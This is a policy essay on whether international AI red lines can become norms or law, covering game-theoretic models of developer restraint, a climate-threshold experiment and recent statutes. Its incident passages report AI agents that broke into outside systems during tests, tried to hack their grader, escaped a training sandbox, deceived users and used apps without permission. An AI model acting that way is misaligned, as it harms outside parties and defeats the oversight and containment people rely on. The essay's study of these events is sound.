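Human control over nuclear launches is probably the red line closest to becoming a norm. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so they are the critical states. The US, Britain and France committed to human control in 2022, and the Biden–Xi statement added China, which makes four of the nine. Finnemore and Sikkink report that an earlier prohibition on poison strengthened the ban on chemical weapons, and the nuclear taboo can strengthen a ban on letting software start a nuclear war in much the same way. But the selection effect is a problem here too, since none of the four is known to have wanted to hand the decision to software.

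### Victims and time

Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Sikkink and Margaret Keck which found that campaigns for norms do especially well when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and when the chain from cause to injury is short. A landmine that takes off a child's leg meets both conditions. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this may also be why norms against smoking became more powerful once people learned that secondhand smoke harms bystanders.

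A few AI harms meet this condition fairly well. When someone uses AI to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, there is an identifiable victim and an obvious culprit, even though the injury isn't bodily. South Korea, Britain and the United States all passed laws against such images in 2024 or 2025. By contrast, an AI system that copies itself to another server has harmed nobody yet. The argument against it depends on several claims about what the system, or a later one, might do next, and reasonable people dispute each of them. Campaigners for limits on AI behavior want a norm against a risk, which is much harder to show people than an injury that has already happened.

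Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The nuclear taboo also developed after people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a crisis were serious but limited, earlier declarations would at least give governments a text to start from. But some red lines are meant to prevent an irreversible loss of control, and a norm that formed only after such a loss would come too late.

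Timing is a problem even without a disaster. Suffrage took most of a century to reach its tipping point, and the nuclear taboo took about fifteen years to become noticeable in American decisions. AI capabilities change within months. When the scientists in Beijing proposed a line against damaging autonomous cyberattacks in March 2024, the worry was mainly about future systems. By September 2026, several leading developers had admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

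The landmine campaign is the best counterexample, since it went from launch to treaty in five years, but it had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Mines were an old technology that armies understood well, few companies' futures depended on them, and the weapon to be banned was the same in 1997 as in 1992. An AI rule tied to a particular amount of computing power or a particular test score may be out of date before the second stage begins, though a rule such as "no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" doesn't have that problem.

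How long a norm takes to spread also depends on how many people need to accept it. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that professions are powerful in getting their members to internalize norms. In their example, doctors learn in training to value life above all else, and they carry that value into whatever institution they join. Only a few thousand people build the most advanced AI systems, many of them know one another, and they move between the same companies. A norm could in principle spread through that group faster than through 193 governments. But AI researchers, unlike doctors, don't have a professional license that they could lose for violating it.

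### Norms against things nobody can see

Even when a norm has had time to develop, it works through embarrassment, and people can't embarrass a government or company over a violation they don't know about. This may be the most serious objection to relying on norms for AI. Seismic stations and satellites would reveal a nuclear explosion within minutes, and deminers dig up land mines and often identify who made them. A developer that lets a model rewrite its own training code inside a private data center leaves no such evidence. If it expects its competitors to be doing the same in secret, the norm may collapse without any publicly known violation.

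Supporters of red lines can reply that outsiders can see some of what AI developers do. Employees talk to reporters. Companies publish incident reports, which is how the public learned about the break-ins during tests. Outside testers can examine any model once it is on sale, and some developers give government institutes access before release. The landmine case had no inspectorate either, and much of the monitoring came from NGOs that gathered reports from the field and published them every year.

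This reply works better for some violators than for others. An engineer in California can call a newspaper at some risk to their career, but one in a Chinese or American military laboratory would risk prison. Outside testers see the models a company chooses to show them, but the most worrying behavior may occur in a model the company uses only internally.

Voluntary disclosure creates another difficulty, because the public gets angry at companies that report incidents and not at those that keep quiet. If Anthropic publishes an embarrassing account of its model and a rival with the same problem publishes nothing, the rival looks safer. A norm against dangerous behavior could therefore lead companies to hide it. Campaigners would do better to start by treating a missing incident report as the violation, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has published one.

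## Whether developers' own interest in avoiding catastrophe does the enforcing

Fear of catastrophe might deter developers from crossing the red lines meant to prevent one, as inspectors and fines would. Hiding a violation can spare a company embarrassment, but it doesn't protect the company from the catastrophe. If a developer secretly lets a model improve itself and then loses control of it, the developer's own staff are in danger whether or not anyone outside hears about the experiment.

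People who reason this way can conclude that such red lines are redundant, because a developer that understands the danger will hold back without promising to. They can also conclude that the red lines are self-enforcing, because developers who all understand the danger will keep an agreement for their own sake.

### Redundant or self-enforcing

An unenforced declaration of red lines arguably makes no difference to what developers do. A developer that expects to die if it crosses a line gains no further reason to hold back by signing, and an unenforced promise won't stop one that thinks the danger is imaginary.

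In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive comes close to the first half of this argument (Amodei, 2026). He believes safe AI is possible, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He also credits "market-like forces" with spreading good practice. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. But he still asks for laws on risk assessment, auditing and the speed at which AI is allowed to improve AI.

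*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if a country understood how deadly superintelligence would be, it would have "no incentive" to rush ahead and would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. Even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies. "They don't want to die either," the page says of rogue nations. The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion about climate treaties, writing that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when avoiding a catastrophic threshold is worth far more than it costs.

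Yet the book's website also says that monitoring and enforcement are necessary, and that military force would be acceptable against a country that pressed ahead, because some leaders might not understand the danger. So neither Amodei's approach nor the website's would rely on self-interest alone.

Red lines are redundant if holding back is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, and self-enforcing if holding back is its best choice as long as its rivals do the same. The second condition is easier to meet, but a developer then needs some reason to believe that its rivals will hold back.

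### Adding a catastrophe to the payoff table

In the skeptics' prisoner's dilemma, each developer got 3 points if both held back and 1 if both crossed. If only one crossed, it got 4 and the other got 0. If any crossing also carries a chance *p* of a disaster that takes *L* = 20 points from each developer, then whenever anyone crosses, each developer loses *p* × 20 points on average, including one that held back.

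If *p* is 2%, the average loss is 0.4. A developer that crosses alone gets 3.6, which is still more than 3, so the dilemma remains. At 5%, the average loss is exactly 1, and crossing alone pays the same as joint restraint. Above 5%, a developer whose rival holds back does better by holding back as well. These are the payoffs at 10%:

| | B holds back | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
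| **A crosses** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by crossing, so joint restraint is stable even without inspections or fines. But joint crossing is also stable, because if B crosses, A faces the same danger whatever it does, and it loses 2 points by holding back but only 1 by crossing. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, in which each side wants to hold back if and only if it expects the other to.

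A shared declaration can matter in this game by changing what each developer expects the other to do. Let *q* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. A does better by holding back if *q* × *p* × 20 is greater than 1. If the risk of disaster, *p*, is 10%, A must think B more likely than not to hold back. At 6%, A must be at least 83% sure, while at 20% it needs to be only 25% sure. A declaration is therefore most useful when developers see a serious danger and are unsure about one another. It achieves little if they already trust each other completely or wouldn't believe anything the other signed.

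B's signature doesn't prove that B will hold back, though. A developer that secretly meant to cross would still want its rival to hold back, because it would then get 2 instead of −1. Robert Aumann's objection to the stag hunters' promises also applies here.

The calculation also assumes that two crossings are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that each crossing carries an independent 10% risk of disaster, so the total risk is 10% if one developer crosses and 19% if both do. If B crosses, A gains 1 point by crossing too but loses 1.8 from the added risk. Holding back is now better for A whatever B does, so the redundancy argument holds. The argument fails if the first system to escape would decide everyone's fate, because a second crossing then adds hardly any risk.

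Even where self-interest restrains developers, it sets a low standard. Both of these developers would cross a red line at a 4% chance of disaster, which people who would share the danger but not the profits might find intolerable.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Suppose developer A puts the chance of disaster at 10% and developer B puts it at 2%. B expects to do better by crossing the red line, whatever A does. A can see this and estimates that it will lose 2 points by holding back and 1 by crossing, so it crosses too. The more optimistic developer therefore determines the outcome, and a declaration doesn't help unless signing or negotiating it changes B's mind about the danger.

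*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that some country might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence if its leaders thought it had a 95% chance of bringing them great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But it argues that those odds are wrong, and that building the technology would be "global suicide."

Leading developers disagree. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI," even as it asks for limits. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because so much depends on how carefully the developer builds and tests its models.

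He is surely right that care matters, but this makes self-enforcement harder, because a developer can consider itself careful and its rivals dangerous. If A thinks its own model carries a 3% risk and B's carries 10%, A expects 3.4 points from crossing the red line alone and 3 from joint restraint. A will then cross while sincerely warning about B, and B may be reasoning the same way about A.

### When other people bear most of the loss

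The 5% tipping point is the 1 point a developer gains by crossing alone divided by the 20 points it would lose in a disaster. If the disaster does the same damage but the developer bears only 4 points of it, the tipping point rises to 25%. If the developer bears less than 1 point, it will cross no matter how likely the disaster is.

Human extinction is the only disaster certain to harm the people who cause it. Even then, a selfish executive would consider only their own death, not the deaths of eight billion people. Most red lines concern smaller harms, which can fall entirely on others. When a government uses AI for social scoring, for example, the harm falls on its citizens, so self-interest gives it no reason to stop.

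Cyberattacks fall in between. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The developer would suffer too, but most of the victims would be outside the company, and a bankrupt company can't compensate them for more than it owns.

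Courts can shift some of the loss back to the developer by making it pay for harm it carelessly causes. Amodei wants to keep that liability but says it is not enough to ensure safety. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that "[t]he incentives do not line up."

### When nobody knows where the line is

So far, both developers have known exactly what would put them in danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. The students didn't know the research was about climate change.

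Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and another €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would lose their own money. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

Before buying any chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges and knew they were nonbinding. Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. In other groups, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. A spinning wheel set the unknown numbers after the students had contributed.

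When the threshold is known, students do better by keeping their promises. If all ten pledge 15 chips each, one who contributes nothing saves €6 but loses €15 because the group falls short. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Including the usual 5 cents per member, the chip is worth 20 cents to each member and €2 to the whole group. But the student who buys it pays €1 and gets only 20 cents back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, in which everyone would rather someone else bought the chip.

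The results were very close to what this reasoning predicts:

| | Threshold and loss known | Only loss uncertain | Only threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average proposed target (chips) | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average pledge per student | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average group contribution | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
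| Students who gave at least what they pledged | 98% | 98% | 18% | 25% |

When the threshold was known, nonbinding pledges worked almost perfectly. Two groups failed, each because a single student gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, students promised slightly more but gave about half as much. Only four of those twenty groups gave enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss. That chance was at most 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

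Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. This suggests that AI developers could cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad a disaster would be, provided they knew what would cause it. But for many limits on AI behavior, they don't know. For example, nobody can say how large a part an AI system can play in designing its successor before people lose control of the process.

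Research could help if it narrowed the uncertainty enough. Barrett and Dannenberg found in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, that groups cooperate when the uncertainty is small and fail once it passes a certain level. With the payoffs in the original game, the range of possible thresholds would have to shrink from 100 chips to about 16 before a student's last €1 chip paid for itself.

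According to EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on "dangerous" thresholds will not succeed*, Dannenberg acknowledged that real climate negotiations are more complex than the game but said that the basic incentive problem is the same. The students' contributions added up, so a generous member could make up for a stingy one. AI may be harder in this respect, because one developer's caution can't cancel out another's recklessness. But the students contributed only once, while AI developers can watch one another for years and adjust.

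The students weren't entirely selfish, either. More than a third of those facing an uncertain threshold bought exactly ten chips, all at the cheap price, although in most groups even those chips cost them more than they got back. This suggests that people may accept a small loss for the group even when they won't make a large sacrifice.

### Racing to a disaster that nobody wants

Real developers also choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

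A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it was going to win anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

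*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *μ* set to 1, it comes out as follows:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 50% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 80% |

No team in the model gains from a disaster, but in three of the four cases teams take large risks because they also want to win. In the remaining case, two moderately hostile teams choose total safety without any agreement. Self-interest can therefore be enough in the model, but it weakens as the number of rivals grows and as they come to fear each other's success. Governments that regard AI as a military contest may fear a rival's success a great deal.

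Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. When two teams have an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each learns only its own capability or both teams'. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but one that sees a rival close behind has to take more risks to stay ahead. This weakens the case for having developers disclose information so that others can check their promises. But the teams in the model cannot use what they learn to make an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree on more safety than each would choose alone.

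### A shelved model and a series of break-ins

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). No law or treaty required OpenAI to withhold the model, and doing so meant giving up a valuable product. People had expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

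The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes restrain itself, but it isn't clear that fear of catastrophe was the reason. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or uses their apps without permission, so OpenAI itself would soon have borne much of the loss. OpenAI also gave up less than it seems, because it had plenty of other models to sell. Gangwar notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A dangerous model that customers liked would be a harder test of whether fear of catastrophe restrains developers.

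The break-ins of 2026 show that developers can also fail to prevent what they have strong reasons to avoid. At several companies, models attacked other companies' systems during tests. According to Amodei, the most serious case involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading their performance. He says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

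The payoff table covers only cases where developers decide to cross a red line, but in these incidents the models crossed without their developers choosing it. Self-interest gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but not the ability to. It also doesn't ensure that executives listen to their own safety staff, and OpenAI's executives reportedly hadn't.

The incidents did make some developers more cautious. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Amodei names the Hugging Face incident as one of two things that convinced him that AI progress had to slow down, and urges every leading developer to act as if it had happened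 to them. Near misses may therefore bring developers' estimates of the danger closer together, which declarations can't do. But people can't count on getting a warning that is serious enough to persuade everyone and mild enough to survive.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on shared limits

That autumn, the two companies began to talk as if they were in a coordination game. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause on its own, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

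Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower is better, and the closely related "pretraining loss" carries the same information. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for releasing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. Accepting that disadvantage makes the proposal more credible than a promise alone, but in the racing model such information also leads close rivals to cut corners.

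Anthropic and OpenAI both went further on November 30. Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). It also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which they called "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." They argued for shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind.

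Like the students' purchase of cheap chips, Anthropic's delay is a real sacrifice made without waiting for anyone else, but a small one compared with what a strict limit might require. A leading company also has a commercial reason to favor limits that apply to everyone, since they would make it harder for others to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race while calling for it to slow down, and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Many online readers were harsher, and one comment quoted by InfoQ accused OpenAI of asking everyone to slow down so that its own models would look less bad.

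On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic. He published the company's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out the details:

- Loss misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
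- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able, at almost no cost.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) had raised the further problem that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Comparing perplexity without adjusting for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026)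 thought a perplexity limit would do some good but that developers could game it, and they preferred other ways of slowing down.

All these objections concern where the line is and how anyone would know a developer had reached it. That kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation in Magdeburg. Pachocki expected transformative new capabilities within a particular range of perplexity but admitted, "I don't know what those capabilities will be."

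The companies could settle the argument by picking a precise number, which would make violations easier to recognize, but disaster wouldn't necessarily begin at that number. A developer that went slightly past it would probably suffer no harm and would know that in advance, so fear of catastrophe can't keep developers within a limit that negotiators chose for convenience. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their threshold because a political one would not have been credible.

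If a small violation won't cause a catastrophe, other parties have to punish it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures such as trade restrictions, which can make staying outside an agreement cost more than joining it. Anthropic has taken a step toward verification by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which could help a rival believe its promises. But Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

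## The case that nonbinding limits later become domestic law

A promise that nobody enforces today may still be worth making, because a legislature could copy it into law a few years later and can add the inspectors and fines that companies leave out of their own proposals. Lawyers call international texts that state rules without creating full legal obligations "soft law", and they say it "hardens" when its rules gain legal force.

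### Why governments start with soft law

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal rank agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give courts or other outside bodies to interpret and apply them. An agreement that is high on all three is hard law, and weakening any of the three makes it softer. By this measure, the Biological Weapons Convention is softer than the Chemical Weapons Convention because it has no inspectorate.

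Abbott and Snidal think governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. It is usually quicker to negotiate, and governments give up less control. If they are unsure how a problem will develop, they can learn more before they bind themselves. Countries that disagree can also sign the same text without settling every dispute. UNESCO's members, for example, could all reject mass surveillance without agreeing on what counts as mass surveillance. But Abbott and Snidal treat soft law as a choice that can be permanent, so a nonbinding text won't necessarily become law.

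The standard example of success is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on December 10, 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. It created no legal obligations. In 1966 the Assembly adopted two treaties that made most of its contents binding, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Both came into force in 1976, twenty-eight years after the declaration. Of the two countries that matter most for AI, the United States has still ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

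### How soft law hardens

A disaster can turn soft law into a treaty much faster. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published nonbinding guidelines on warning other countries about a release of radioactive material. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments drew on the guidelines to write a treaty on early notification, which they adopted that September. The guidelines probably saved them a good deal of drafting, though Chernobyl was the reason they acted. A nonbinding text can therefore influence a law's content even if it has nothing to do with why the law passes.

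Courts can also give a declaration legal effect. In 1980 a US appeals court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a former police official who they said had tortured their son to death. The judges cited the Universal Declaration as part of their evidence that international law already prohibited torture.

Governments can also act through their purchasing. Japan has no binding AI law that covers general-purpose models, but its 2026 procurement guideline requires companies selling generative AI to the government to pass tests before release and again after a major update. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a text that creates no enforceable legal duty but suppliers have to follow if they want the contract.

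Regulators have similar power over companies they already supervise. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its license. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and industry resisted at first. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI, which is close to what the imagined ban on impersonation would require.

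Engineers and companies write most technical standards as voluntary guides, but a standard gains legal effect when a law refers to it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a developer complies with the law if it follows an official "harmonized" standard. No harmonized standard exists yet for general-purpose AI models. So far, AI promises have mostly become law through statutes.

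### From company frameworks to statutes

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted one by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

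| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Does it forbid crossing a line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Only a line in the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | No; legislators dropped a ban on unreasonably risky models |
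| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Signers of the Code must not proceed if risks exceed limits they set themselves |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and handle catastrophic risks. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), also applies to large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine.

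If a company's framework says it will never release a model that gives a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, California's SB 53 makes releasing one illegal, even though legislators never voted on that limit. But the company can change the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company for abandoning a red line secretly but not for doing so openly. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can be punished for breaking specific commitments.

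A company can also separate its legal commitments from its more ambitious ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, separate from its better-known policy. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the latter in February 2026. SB 53 was already in force but did not require Anthropic to keep that promise.

The fine is also small. For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is negligible. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million.

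New York came closer to enacting a red line. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and base the law on SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

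The EU's rules have the most force. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do so, and its signers agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. But Schwab and colleagues point out that the Code binds only its signers and, unlike a harmonized standard, doesn't give them a presumption of compliance with the Act. Lawmakers have since removed the European Commission's power to extend the Code to everyone. Meta declined to sign, so it has to comply with the Act in some other way.

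The Commission, the sole enforcer of these rules, has also had to interpret them broadly. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written with finished AI systems in mind, and it might not have covered a cyberattack on a model if the attack caused no physical damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission filled this gap with nonbinding guidelines, which say that serious cybersecurity breaches also count.

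California went further on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills regulating outside auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was setting its own standards before national and international ones were ready. The laws could make audits more trustworthy, but they don't forbid any AI capability.

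Nine days later, amid alarm over AI systems that had acted without permission, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A company can break the law by breaking a promise that no law required it to make. The US Federal Trade Commission can sue a business for misleading consumers about something that matters to them, without proving that the business intended to mislead them. It has used this power since the 1990s to police privacy policies. In 1998 GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, settled charges that it had misled customers about how it used their information. Congress had passed no general privacy law, but whatever GeoCities told customers about its use of their data had to be true. Facebook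 agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement over its privacy promises.

An AI developer that advertised outside testing of every model and then skipped it would run a similar risk. The commission would have a harder case if the promise appeared only in a technical policy that few customers had read, because it would have to show that the promise mattered to them.

Investors can also sue over false statements, but they generally have to show that executives knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the falsehood cost investors money. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague ideals. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its standards of conduct, and shareholders claimed that its ethics code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered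 the code aspirational. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer "we aim to" over "we will not" when they edit a safety framework.

SB 53 removes some of these obstacles. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The attorney general doesn't need to find a customer who relied on the statement or an investor who lost money. However, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer that is honestly mistaken about a poorly understood model could often use that defense.

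A fine for lying means that a developer's report on its own safety is no longer pure cheap talk, and SB 53's protection for whistleblowers makes a lie more likely to be discovered. But a developer may find a $1 million fine worth paying if the truth would delay a valuable model.

Governments face much less legal risk from their own declarations. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the judges relied on France's intention to be bound, and diplomats who call an AI declaration nonbinding make clear that they have no such intention.

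### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

If declarations reliably became law, national rules should by now resemble the international red lines. The best available check is a study by Schwab and colleagues of twenty "middle powers," which they define as places that influence how AI is used but host no frontier developer. The group includes the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. It excludes the United States and China, so the study does not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

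Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They recorded what each provision required, who had to comply and whether it was binding. They also counted a completed search that turned up nothing as a finding. An AI model helped them locate and classify many of the provisions, but a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

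Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the total. The provisions included 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concerned how people use AI, 24 what a system can do, and 13 harmful results. About half of the prohibitions on use were binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

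The prohibitions covered some of the international red lines more than others. Schwab and colleagues compared them with the six areas of agreement from the Global Call's workshops, which included manipulation, children's safety and loss of control. About 43% of the prohibitions fell into one of those areas, and most of these protected children or restricted manipulation. Only one prohibition covered help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive cyber capabilities. The share rose to 54% under a broader list that included human rights, because the EU's bans on certain kinds of surveillance then counted.

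Rules on loss of control have little in common, so negotiators would have trouble finding shared wording. Under ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates, AI should not hurt or deceive people on its own initiative. New South Wales asks agencies about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, while India recommends human approval for critical actions. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

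Many of the rules would also be hard to enforce. More than half of the prohibitions have no one assigned to detect violations. The problem is worse for absolute bans, the closest thing to red lines, where 27 of 39 have no means of detection. These 27 tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing to uncover violations.

Schwab and colleagues found the most prohibitions where countries already had a suitable law, such as a criminal code or an online safety act. Legislators who wanted to ban AI-generated images of child abuse, for example, could extend an existing ban. They had no comparable law to extend to models that resist being shut down. This suggests that limits on how people use AI become law more easily than limits on how models behave. The pattern also weakens the case that declarations matter, because countries that already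 protected children would probably have dealt with AI images without an international appeal.

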